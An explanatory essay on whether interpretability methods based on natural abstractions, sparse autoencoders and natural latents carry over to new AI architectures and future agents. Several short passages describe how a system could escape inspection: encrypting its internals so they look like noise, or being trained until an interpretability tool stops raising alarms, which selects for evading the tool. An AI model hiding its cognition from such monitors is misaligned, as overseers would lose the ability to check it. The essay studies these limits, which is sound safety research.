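# Do Interpretability Results from Abstraction-Discovery Algorithms Generalise Across AI Architectures and Future Agents?

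## What is an abstraction, and what could carry over from one AI system to another?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained system as well as its outputs. It exists because of how people build neural networks, the systems behind current AI. Developers choose a design and a training procedure, and training then sets the weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine what the network does. Nobody writes the resulting program, and researchers have learned to read only parts of it, mainly in one design. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, name the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, as its primary subject of study.

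Researchers may have to redo some of that work if later systems have a different design. Some think this won't be necessary, because an algorithm that correctly identifies the abstractions a mind uses would work on any mind. Whether they are right depends on what an abstraction is and what has to carry over.

### Abstraction, and the gas in the box

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information relevant elsewhere and drops the rest. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a computer chip. In principle, one could describe a running chip electron by electron. An engineer who tracks only the voltages at various points can predict its behaviour almost as well with far fewer variables. Usually the engineer can ignore the voltages too and treat the chip as an idealised logic circuit. Sometimes a dropped detail turns out to matter and the summary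 fails, but this is rare for a good abstraction.

The chip example leaves open the possibility that the summary might be merely convenient for engineers. The standard example in this literature, a gas in a sealed box, is meant to rule that out. John Wentworth, who is responsible for much of the work on abstraction in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), describes it in *The Plan* (2025), an annual statement of his research programme. Even if an observer knows the position and velocity of every molecule almost exactly, each collision multiplies any error. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, he estimates that for billiard balls the error roughly doubles with each collision. At that rate, an error of one nanometre exceeds ten centimetres after 27 collisions, and a molecule of ordinary air collides billions of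 times a second.

More precise measurement extends prediction only slightly. Wentworth illustrates this with a quantity written in binary. To know its first ten digits at the second time step, one needs eleven digits from the first step. Predicting the third step takes twelve, and each further step takes one more.

Collisions do not change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. After a short time, nothing else the observer knew at the start helps predict what the gas will do. The best possible prediction uses those three numbers and the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the formula for how molecular speeds are spread at a given temperature.

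This argument does not depend on who the observer is. *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* concludes that even a superintelligence would track the conserved quantities and make the same predictions about the gas as a human scientist. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, raised a version of the objection that a sufficiently powerful observer could start with no error. He asked why anyone should be uncertain in a deterministic universe. Wentworth replied that an observer is a small part of the universe it observes. Many different states of the gas produce the same reading on its instruments, and the atoms that make up its memory cannot record the states of all the other atoms. That seems right for any physical observer, and it is enough for the argument, which only requires the initial error to be above zero.

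The gas is a favourable example, though, because physics supplies a short list of conserved quantities for it, and no such list exists for dogs or contracts. The argument also establishes which information survives, but not how an observer represents it. For an ideal gas with a known number of molecules, total energy and temperature carry the same information, so one observer could store the energy and another the temperature. Wentworth's later mathematics, which formalises the idea as a natural latent, has the same gap. According to *The Plan*, it constrains what information gets passed around much more than how that information is represented. The representation matters a great deal to anyone who wants to find an abstraction inside a network.

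### What there is to find inside a network

When a network processes an input, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. The activations at any one place in the network form a list of fixed length, say 4,000 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents some property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the pattern predict the presence of the concept and that changing the pattern change the network's behaviour accordingly.

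Researchers first looked for features in single neurons, the individual numbers in the list. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks store more features than they have dimensions. Researchers then turned to directions, which are vectors in activation space. Projecting the activations onto a direction gives an estimate of how strongly a concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activations can push the network's behaviour towards that concept. Many concepts behave this way, but there are known exceptions.

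A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that searches for such directions without a list of concepts to look for, which makes it an abstraction-discovery algorithm in a modest sense. It takes the activations *h* and rewrites them as *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions in a large learned dictionary and *z* gives the strength of each. Training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

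The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them, so that each input is represented as a combination of a few features. People, or other AI models, then work out what each feature means from the inputs that activate it. The reconstructions are imperfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers put the reconstructions from a 16-million-entry dictionary back into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

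Two networks could hold the same abstraction in quite different places, because where a feature sits depends on the architecture, the design that fixes which computations a network performs and how they connect. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a running memory at each step. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for every word or fragment of a word, and components called attention heads let each position fetch information from others. Each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. A state-space model also keeps a running memory of fixed size, but its update is simpler and largely linear, which lets hardware process long sequences in parallel during training. A transformer can therefore look up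 an earlier word at that word's own position, while a recurrent or state-space model can use only what it has kept in its memory.

### Looking in the world or looking in the network

*The Plan* distinguishes "territory-first" from "mind-first" work, and algorithms for finding abstractions fall into both categories. Territory-first algorithms take data about the world as input. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposed to simulate a physical system in detail, compute which information about one part is still relevant to distant parts, and see how small a summary can hold that information. Brute force would require integrating over enormous numbers of noise variables, so the first task was to find practical algorithms. He hoped to end up with something like a thermometer for abstractions, a tool that one could place in an environment to output the abstractions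 found there in a standard format.

Methods on the mind side take a trained network as input. They include sparse autoencoders and the plan to train several architectures on images or video of real physical systems and check whether the networks come to represent similar things.

A territory-side algorithm doesn't analyze a network, so changes in network design can't break it. For the same reason, it gives no information about any particular AI system. Someone still has to check whether the system has learned the abstraction, which *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* lists as a separate unsolved problem. A mind-side algorithm does give information about a particular system, but it relies on some assumption about how networks store things, which a new design may violate. *The Plan* describes this side as the less understood of the two. There is still no account of how structure in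 the data takes the form it does in the weights.

### Method, finding and tool

"Interpretability results generalise" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about it are sometimes talking about different ones.

A method is a procedure for studying a system, such as training a sparse autoencoder. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on both Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, so the method can carry over from one model to another. But Sharkey and colleagues point out that it was designed for features spread over the neurons of a single layer, and that even within transformers it is not obvious how to apply it to information spread across attention heads or across layers.

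A finding is a fact about a system, such as the presence of induction heads in language models. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If a text has already mentioned "Harry Potter", for example, they lead the model to predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". A network without attention heads cannot literally contain an induction head, but it might contain some other routine that does the same copying. How far the finding generalises therefore depends partly on whether it is worded as a claim about attention heads or about copying. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between weak universality, the claim that separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms however they encode them, and strong universality, the claim that the internal representations themselves converge. They judge the weak claim better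 supported.

A tool is a finished instrument, such as Gemma Scope, the published collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. Its dictionaries consist of directions in Gemma 2's activation space, so they cannot be applied to a network whose activation lists have a different length. A second copy of Gemma 2, trained from a different random start, would have lists of the right length. But no operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes, so the same feature could point in a different direction, and in that case the old dictionary would need translating or retraining. A tool can therefore fail on a nearly identical system even when the method used to build it works on a very different one.

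### How far is far?

The other half of the question is what the result has to carry over *to*. In rising order of distance:

1. Another training run: the same design and data, with different random starting weights.
2. Another size: the same design with more or fewer weights.
3. Another architecture: a state-space model, say, in place of a transformer.
4. Another training paradigm: learning by trial and error for a reward, for example, where the first system learned to predict text.
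5. A future agent, which may differ in all of these respects and in others that nobody has yet described.

Finding the same abstractions in two similar AI systems does not establish that less similar systems will share them, because something the two systems had in common may have produced the agreement. For example, if a convolutional network and a transformer learn the same features from the same photographs, the photographs may be the reason. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), an explanatory essay on Wentworth's programme, predicts that AI systems will share human abstractions largely to the extent that their data and background knowledge match ours.

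One finding can carry over at a larger distance while another fails at a smaller one. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that language models of different sizes seem consistently to have heads that behave like induction heads, which is agreement at the second distance. They also cite experiments on small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. Networks with the same architecture, shown the same data in the same order, ended up with different representations, which is a failure at the first distance. Researchers therefore have to establish success separately for each finding and each distance. They cannot directly test the fifth distance, which is why the debate about future agents relies so heavily on theory.

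### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theory most often called on is the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits it into three claims.

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
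- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Read literally, the human-compatibility and convergence claims presuppose the first claim, because both refer to the summaries it describes. The substance of each can still be true on its own.

Abstractability means that small summaries of a system exist, but this gives two minds no reason to settle on the same one. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine a rotating gear with rotational velocity *v* and temperature *T*. One mind tracks both quantities, and another tracks only the combination *av* + *bT*, for some arbitrary numbers *a* and *b*. Both summaries are small and leave out the motion of individual atoms. Since *a* and *b* can take any values, there are infinitely many such summaries.

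AI systems might also converge on the same abstractions as each other but not on ours. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. A person would add and carry. If every network trained on that task used the Fourier method, the networks would share an abstraction that differs from the human one, though researchers were later able to understand it. Conversely, human concepts might summarise the physical world well even if machines use different ones. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely heavily on texture where people rely on shape, and *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* counts this as a clear case of a machine learning a different abstraction.

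Networks might also agree with each other and with people even if the physical world had no privileged summaries, because systems trained on human writing could pick up human categories from that writing. Today this agreement would look just like success, but it would give no assurance about a future system that learned from something else.

Each claim also comes in weaker and stronger versions. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but will acquire it from a few examples, so a sensible version of convergence is about what minds *can* learn once it matters to them. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* takes from John Maxwell a distinction between one definitive set of abstractions on which all minds converge and a limited menu from which different minds choose. Polynesian sailors navigated with concepts that modern sailors would struggle to follow, which is evidence against the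 single set but much weaker evidence against the menu. Human-compatibility also doesn't require every human concept to be a natural abstraction. Wentworth allowed on AXRP that people may sometimes have missed the natural boundaries, and suggested that a sign of this would be a word that speakers constantly misunderstand one another over.

Even if all three claims were true, researchers would still have to extract the abstractions from the system. In the same interview, Wentworth observed that a system could behave optimally while encrypting its inputs and decrypting only at the output, so that everything in between looked like pure noise. He expects real training to favour more orderly internals, because it tends to select solutions that survive small changes to the weights or the data. This is a further assumption about how training works, which the three claims do not include.

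## Why would the right abstraction algorithm work on any agent?

In 2022, Wentworth listed three things that a general method of interpretability would have to achieve. He was replying to Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who had argued that most research plans miss the hard parts of the problem.

The method should keep working when a system's architecture, training or ontology (the set of concepts it uses to represent the world) changes, without a large new effort from researchers each time. An ontology can change while a system is running, much as a chemist might stop thinking of heat as a fluid and start thinking of it as motion.

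The structures that the method finds should also correspond robustly to something people recognise. This could be mathematical, such as a search process (a routine that looks through possible actions for one that achieves a goal), or something in the world, such as trees. Wentworth wants a firm link between the internal structure and actual trees, and another between actual trees and the human concept. Internal signals that only loosely correlate with trees would not be enough.

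Finally, no important or dangerous thinking should take place outside the structures that the method recognises. In *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* (2022), Wentworth argues that most of a technique's value for alignment comes from the guarantee that it missed nothing. If developers keep changing a design until their tool shows no problems, they may have selected a design whose problems the tool can't detect.

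The requirement that a method work on new designs is easy to meet on its own. Printing out the weights works on every neural network, but it explains almost nothing. Individual neurons and weights are simple, but as Wentworth points out, someone can understand a hundred parts separately and still not understand the system they make up.

He thinks natural abstractions fit the requirement that nothing be missed well, because they contain all the information relevant at a distance, so a system gains no capability by using anything else. That doesn't seem to follow. A system might use an unnatural encoding that gains it nothing, if training happened to find it and it had no drawbacks. Some useful information also matters only locally. For example, a robot's grip depends on details of the surface under its fingers that make no difference across the room.

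### "We don't get to choose the ontology"

Current methods mostly start by deciding which parts of a network to treat as units. Wentworth criticises this in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, an earlier edition of his annual plan. One of his examples is ROME, a technique that edits facts in a language model by adjusting low-rank components of its weight matrices (simple patterns that account for part of what a matrix does). *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay by the independent researcher Thane Ruthenis, describes such an edit, which changed the Eiffel Tower's location in the model to Rome. The model then treated the tower as being in Rome in conversations about the tower, but did not mention it in conversations about Rome.

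Wentworth attributes the unreliability of edits like this to researchers choosing the unit for convenience. Neurons, low-rank components and directions in activation space are easy to measure, but that is no reason to think they are the network's units of meaning. He regards polysemanticity, where one unit has several unrelated meanings, as a symptom of choosing the wrong unit.

He illustrates the mistake with an office. A manager divides a project between a team that piles up rocks and a team that tests widgets, and tells them to consult each other only about floor space. The widget team plans to install a giant resonator that will shake the whole building. Since it fits in the team's floor space, the manager approves it without asking anyone else. The division failed because the manager chose it without studying the work. Similarly, someone who models a neural network as a decision tree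 (a chart of yes-or-no questions) may need an absurdly large tree, and may wrongly conclude that the network is hopelessly complicated.

Wentworth used to suspect, as many people do, that no choice of units would help because the world is complicated at every scale. Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits helped change his mind by convincing him that evolved gene-regulatory networks are full of structure that people can understand. These networks do not look random, though one might expect them to, because mutations can easily make one gene-regulating protein control another.

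He also argues that units only need to be approximately right, as long as they are approximately right everywhere. Suppose a stated objective *V* differs from the true objective *U* by at most ε in every situation. If *x* maximises *V*, then for any alternative *y*,

*U*(*x*) ≥ *V*(*x*) − ε ≥ *V*(*y*) − ε ≥ *U*(*y*) − 2ε,

so optimising the stated objective costs at most 2ε. The serious failures come from approximations that break down completely in some region. A Soviet factory judged by the number of nails it makes can turn out vast numbers of useless thumbtacks.

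Wentworth believes some definitions are robust enough to avoid this. His example is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Even if engineers design a device so that its stray radio signal has zero correlation with its internal signals, an adversary could still extract secrets using more complicated statistics. But if the mutual information between the two is zero, no analysis of the radio signal can recover anything about the internal signals.

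This supports the search for better definitions, but it doesn't show that polysemanticity comes from choosing the wrong kind of unit. If networks store more features than they have dimensions, single neurons would have several meanings even if directions were the right units. The diagnosis is also hard to test, because until someone can say in advance what the right units are, every failure can be blamed on a bad choice of units.

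### The hoped-for theorem

Wentworth wants to replace the guess with a theorem. His mathematics of natural latents is meant to establish which structures in an environment are natural abstractions. The other half of the work is to establish which structures inside a trained or evolved system are its natural units of representation. He first approached this half through "selection theorems", which would state what internal structure training or evolution favours across a broad class of environments. By 2023 he thought that singular learning theory, which relates what a model learns to the geometry of the sets of weights that perform well, had the right conceptual picture for it.

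The hope in the 2023 plan is to combine the two halves in one theorem. The theorem would establish that certain structures in any system under selection pressure, including brains and neural networks, tend to correspond to natural abstractions in the system's environment. If a structure in a brain and a structure in a network both correspond to trees, researchers could use that shared correspondence to translate between them.

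*How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* explains how this would carry results from one architecture to another:

1. Researchers probe a network and find a circuit, a group of connected components that does an identifiable job, such as filtering an image for some pattern.
2. They work backwards through the theorem to find which feature of the environment caused training to produce that circuit.
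3. They work forwards through the theorem to find the circuit that the same feature would have produced in a second network, even if its architecture is different.

Researchers could skip the theorem and search the two networks directly for matching structures. Wentworth objects that this is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. A reader suggested showing both networks the same images and pairing the nodes that respond alike, which would take less computation. Wentworth answered that the relevant information is not always in single nodes. With direct matching, researchers also can't tell in advance when a change of architecture will break it. The reader's suggestion still seems a reasonable way to find candidate matches, but only for the inputs tested.

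The procedure applies to networks trained on similar data, so it handles a change of architecture much better than a future agent with a different history. Wentworth also says that a structure that does not appear robustly across networks was an accident of one network and probably would not have been useful for later ones. That makes sense for accumulating general knowledge, but for safety, such an accident might be what makes a network dangerous, and a method that looks only for recurring structures would miss it.

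The larger problem is that the theorem does not exist. Wentworth was unsure what such theorems should state when he launched the project in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A year later he still listed the theorems as the main gap, and in 2023 combining them was still a hope.

### The pragmascope

Wentworth thinks the theorem would let researchers build a "pragmascope", from the Greek *pragma*, a thing. They would train a network on some environment, look at the internal structures that the theorem picks out, and translate these into a standard form that people can read. The output would be a list of what counts as a "thing" in that environment. The pragmascope would serve the same purpose as his original proposal, the thermometer for abstractions, with a trained network as the sensor.

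Wentworth's comparison with a thermometer also shows what a pragmascope depends on. A thermometer is useful because a single number for each object predicts which way heat will flow between any two of them. If heat instead flowed from red objects to blue ones, from blue to green and from green back to red, no single number per object could predict its direction, and nobody could build a thermometer. A pragmascope likewise needs different minds in the same environment to settle on overlapping abstractions. Otherwise, its readings would reflect whichever network the researchers happened to train.

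Researchers building a pragmascope therefore could not assume convergence, but they could test for it by running a prototype on several kinds of network trained in one environment and comparing the results. They would need a method of extracting abstractions before they had a theorem to justify it, and they might choose a bad one. Wentworth warns that ad hoc mathematical definitions are the main way inexperienced theorists end up choosing the ontology themselves, and that experiments can at best reveal this mistake, not correct it, so his own definitions must not be ad hoc either.

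### Ruthenis and the shortest description

In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis proposes to reach the same abstractions by building a new world-model instead of reading them out of a network. This world-model, a representation of how the world works, would be written in a symbolic language that people can read.

Ruthenis starts from the fact that people can understand the world. Human working memory is small, so we deal with complicated things by breaking them into parts. A biologist explains organs in terms of tissues, and tissues in terms of cells. Ruthenis infers that the universe can be described in a series of steps, each simple given the previous ones. He regards this as an objective fact about the data and expects compression to uncover it.

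The reason is that a short description avoids repetition. Take two measurements, *X* and *Y*, which share some information. Describing them separately takes *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) bits on average, where *H* is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a variable. Describing them together takes only

*H*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* is their mutual information. If each takes 10 bits and they share 6, the separate descriptions use 20 bits. An efficient compressor could, ideally, write the shared 6 bits once and add 4 for each measurement, using 14. The shared part is a small abstraction. Applied at every level, the same economy should produce a hierarchy in which each higher-level variable holds what the variables below it have in common.

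On this view, researchers only need to extract what Ruthenis calls an "objectively privileged structure", without defining what makes a model interpretable to a human mind in particular. He does allow for human readers in his choice of language, measuring length in something like Python so that the result will be readable. If some alien language suits the universe better, the compressor would first have to define it in Python, and Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps that a person could follow. Defining it as a neural network would take a long program, because every weight would have to be written out separately. He compares the remaining work to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

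The weak point is the claim that the shortest description would contain high-level concepts. A reader pointed out to Ruthenis that if the lowest-level laws of physics are very simple, those laws plus the initial state of the universe already generate everything that happens, so adding concepts such as cells and economies would only make the description longer. Ruthenis accepted this and offered a different argument. Because small errors grow, reproducing a longer history requires specifying the initial state to more digits, and describing later events at a high level may be a shorter way to specify those digits. He called this reasoning "pretty raw", and it does not seem to settle the matter.

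A practical compressor avoids the problem because it has far too little computing power to simulate the universe from its first moments, so it would have to use higher-level regularities instead. But which regularities are worth using depends partly on its memory and speed, and an agent with very different limits might prefer others. The structure could still be widely shared, though it would be privileged only for agents with roughly similar resources, which is a weaker claim than Ruthenis makes.

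### Six premises

An algorithm that correctly identifies the abstractions in any mind works on any mind by definition. The claim becomes interesting when "correctly" means something that researchers can check on the systems they have. To get from there to systems that nobody has built, one needs roughly six premises:

1. Summaries exist: the world has low-dimensional summaries that keep most of the relevant information.
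2. Minds converge on them.
3. Researchers can recover them from inside a system.
4. People can recognise what they have recovered.
5. The summaries cover all the important cognition.
6. All this stays true as systems change.

Wentworth and Ruthenis both assert that summaries exist. Wentworth argues that science could not work as it does without them. Billions of things could in principle affect the speed of a sled on a slope, from its weight to the phase of the moon, yet an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets consistent results. If some domain had no such summaries, an abstraction-discovery algorithm would find nothing compact there, and its output would be about as hard to understand as the raw data.

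Convergence is Wentworth's central claim, but he has acknowledged that nobody has definitively shown that a wide variety of cognitive systems use abstractions in his formal sense. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research group's introduction to the subject, leaves the question open. People share concepts such as "cat" and "pain" but disagree about where green becomes blue, or what counts as freedom. Without convergence, a general algorithm might still report each mind's private concepts accurately. But researchers would have to learn a new set of concepts for every system, and findings about one would be of little use in understanding the next.

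The hoped-for theorem would supply the third premise, recovery. Wentworth once tried a simple version of the task on biologists' equations for how *E. coli* bacteria move towards food. He searched the equations for an embedded naive Bayes model, a basic kind of probabilistic model. The calculation was so numerically unstable that he concluded the definition left the answer badly underdetermined. Ruthenis is more hopeful about recovery. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he reasons that many parts of an advanced AI, including its planner, would need to look up any concept in its world-model, so the concepts should share a consistent format, and researchers who deciphered it could read all of them at once. He admits that the Eiffel Tower edit is evidence against this for current models. He thinks either that researchers have failed to find the unified world-model or that it appears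 only in more capable systems. If recovery fails, the right abstractions could be present in a system without being of any use to researchers. Ruthenis's later plan to build a world-model from scratch avoids this problem but gives up any direct view of what an existing AI is thinking.

Wentworth argues that people would recognise the result because human concepts are themselves natural abstractions. Ruthenis adds that, in an unfamiliar field, the AI's concepts would be ones people would eventually have reached themselves. This premise can fail to different degrees, depending on how hard the concepts are to learn. A safety team with a year to spare could still use a concept that takes a physicist a year to learn, but no one could act on even an accurate readout of a concept that nobody can learn.

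Wentworth and Ruthenis disagree about how much of an AI's cognition this approach would cover. Wentworth requires that no important cognition bypass the recognised structures, and believes natural abstractions can meet this requirement. In the same essay, Ruthenis expects the insides of an AI's heuristics to be incomprehensible and ad hoc, so that researchers could interpret them only one at a time, and he thinks even the format of plans may differ between systems. He argues that access to the world-model would be enough anyway, because developers could use its concepts to specify what they want the AI to pursue. If he is right about heuristics, developers could use this kind of interpretability to help direct an AI, but not to certify that it is safe.

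The last premise is that concepts persist as an agent learns more, which corresponds to the first of the requirements Wentworth gave Soares. Wentworth is optimistic because learning more about something usually leaves the concept in place. When people discovered under a microscope that wood is made of cells, they still meant the same things by "trees". Ruthenis relies on a similar continuity when he expects a chain of simple definitions to connect an old ontology to a new one. If concepts can instead be replaced, a result would hold only until the system next reorganised its concepts, and someone would have to notice when that happened.

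The full argument needs all six premises, but weaker conclusions need fewer. A method can carry over to a new agent without convergence, as long as there are summaries to find and the method's assumptions still hold. Findings about which concepts an agent has carry over only if there is convergence. A finished tool would carry over only if the new agent also stored its concepts in the same places, which none of the six premises guarantees.

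### Can a method look inside and still be general?

Some researchers use "model-agnostic" only for methods that treat the model as a black box, changing the input and observing the output. Such methods would work equally well on a transformer, a set of water-filled pipes or a person following written instructions, but they can miss a great deal of how the model works. Suppose an image classifier recognises dolphins by background colour when they are in water and by shape when they are not. Someone who tests it only on photographs taken at sea will not discover that it also uses shape.

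Wentworth objects to this use of the term. He sees no reason a method must ignore a model's internals to apply to new architectures, and he expects alignment to depend on methods that look inside and still generalise. One reply was that looking inside means expecting to find something specific there, which ties a method to one kind of model.

Another reply is that a general description of the inside is possible but may not be useful. Any deterministic model can be described as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer. This covers every architecture, including those not yet invented. But very little can be proved about all Turing machines, and some of what can be proved is discouraging. For example, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Turing machines also include Wentworth's own example of a system that encrypts everything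 between input and output.

A useful theorem about "any agent" therefore has to cover a narrower class than all possible programs. Most current interpretability work narrows the class by architecture, for example by assuming a residual stream. Selection theorems would narrow it by history instead, to systems that training or evolution shaped to perform well in some environment. A future agent could have an unfamiliar architecture and still belong to that class, so the objection does not rule out Wentworth's approach.

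A theorem that assumes only that a system performs well may be able to show that the system must contain certain information, without showing where. Finding where will probably require more assumptions about the system, and a new design could violate any of them. Even a theorem about all systems produced by ordinary training would leave some systems out. If developers train a model until their interpretability tool stops raising alarms, training also selects for avoiding the tool, and the theorem would no longer apply.

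## When are two agents' concepts guaranteed to be translatable?

Of the six premises, convergence has the most mathematics behind it. It needs mathematical support because two minds can make the same predictions with different concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem well known by arguing that two theories may agree on everything observable and still have quite different internal structures. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which conditions on a concept guarantee that another agent with the same predictions has the information needed to reconstruct it.

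In one thought experiment, two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the states of two separate regions of a gas, and assign the same probability to every combination of their values. Each agent explains why the observables are related using a latent variable, a quantity it does not observe directly. Alice's latent, Λᴬ, might be temperature, while Bob's, Λᴮ, might be something that has no human name.

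Alice wants a guarantee that her latent Λᴬ is a function of Bob's latent Λᴮ, so that anyone who knew the value of Λᴮ could in principle work out the value of Λᴬ. Since she can't inspect Bob, the guarantee has to hold for any latent he might use to explain the observables.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent of one another given Λ:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

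For example, early rolls of a die of unknown bias help to predict later rolls, but only because they reveal the bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more from them. Real latents usually leave the observables slightly related. Wentworth and Lorell measure this error with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two observables it equals the mutual information that remains between them given the latent, so approximate mediation means

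*I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) ≤ εₘ.

A latent is redundant if either observable alone is enough to determine it. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch shows the colour. In the exact case, Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. In the approximate case, a little uncertainty about Λ may remain, measured as entropy:

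*H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≤ εᵣ and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≤ εᵣ.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Either is easy to satisfy alone. For example, a complete record of *X*₁ mediates but contains far too much information, and the number 7 is redundant because it contains no information, so its value is known without observing anything. Temperature comes close to satisfying both conditions for a gas at equilibrium, since it can be measured from any one region and the regions' molecular details are otherwise almost unrelated.

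### The two theorems

By Theorem 1, a latent Λ that mediates between the observables determines any other latent Λ′ that is redundant across them.

Intuitively, whatever *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common must pass through the mediator, Λ. In the exact case, one can compute the redundant variable Λ′ from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone and get the same answer. Given Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the two answers are too. Two quantities that are independent and always equal cannot vary, so Λ′ has only one possible value once Λ is fixed.

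If the conditions hold only approximately, the result becomes

*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ εₘ + 2εᵣ.

This follows from splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into the part that would remain after learning *X*₁ and the part that learning *X*₁ would remove. The first part is at most εᵣ, because *X*₁ nearly determines Λ′. The second part is the information *X*₁ gives about Λ′ beyond what Λ already gives. Because *X*₂ also nearly determines Λ′, the second part is at most εᵣ more than the information *X*₁ gives about *X*₂ once Λ is known, which is itself at most εₘ.

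A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains all its information. It is also the largest redundant latent. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other.

By Theorem 2, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. The "if" half is Theorem 1, with Bob's latent as the mediator. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob may simply use *X*₁ as his latent. It mediates trivially, because someone who knows *X*₁ learns nothing more about *X*₂ by looking at *X*₁ again. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of *X*₁, and it must also be a function of *X*₂, since Bob could have used that instead. This is the redundancy condition. Her latent mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

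The "only if" half therefore relies on an unusual case in which Bob's only concept is a raw record of one observable. If Alice knew more about the latents Bob was likely to use, she might not need redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that their conditions are the most general ones without further constraints. Two agents may still share a concept that isn't a natural latent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

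The "if" half is also weaker than it may seem, because a redundant latent is a function of *X*₁ alone. Any agent that remembers *X*₁ in full could compute it, whatever the agent's own concepts are. The theorem is more informative about agents that discard the raw data and keep a summary. If the summary still accounts for how the observables are related, it must contain the information in Alice's concept.

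### Noisy bits and biased coins

Suppose the hidden quantity is a fair bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each observable is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The errors are independent, so the bit mediates exactly. But someone who sees one copy still has

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

of uncertainty about it, out of an original 1 bit. Redundancy fails badly. If Bob takes *X*₁ as his latent, he has a full explanation of how the two observables are related, and it gives the wrong value for Alice's bit one time in ten. The bound from Theorem 1 is 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits, which is hardly better than no bound.

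Alice could not fix this by choosing a different latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when some function of *X*₁ always equals some function of *X*₂, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given that shared value. Here all four combinations of readings can occur, so only constant functions always agree. Conditioning on a constant does not make the readings independent, because they agree 82% of the time and independent readings would agree only half the time.

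Now let each observable consist of eleven independent copies of the bit, each still wrong 10% of the time. A majority vote within one observable is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the remaining uncertainty about the bit is below 0.004 bits. By Theorem 1, any latent that mediates exactly now determines the bit to within 0.008 bits. The hidden bit is the same as before, but it is now an approximate natural latent because each observable provides much more evidence about it. The same reasoning applies to temperature, since even a small region of gas contains an enormous number of molecules.

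In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever of heads and tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is approximately redundant, because the second batch almost always reveals the median of the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average.

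Nearly all this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits, which agrees with the exact figure. Theorem 1 implies that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. The true bound is half that, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

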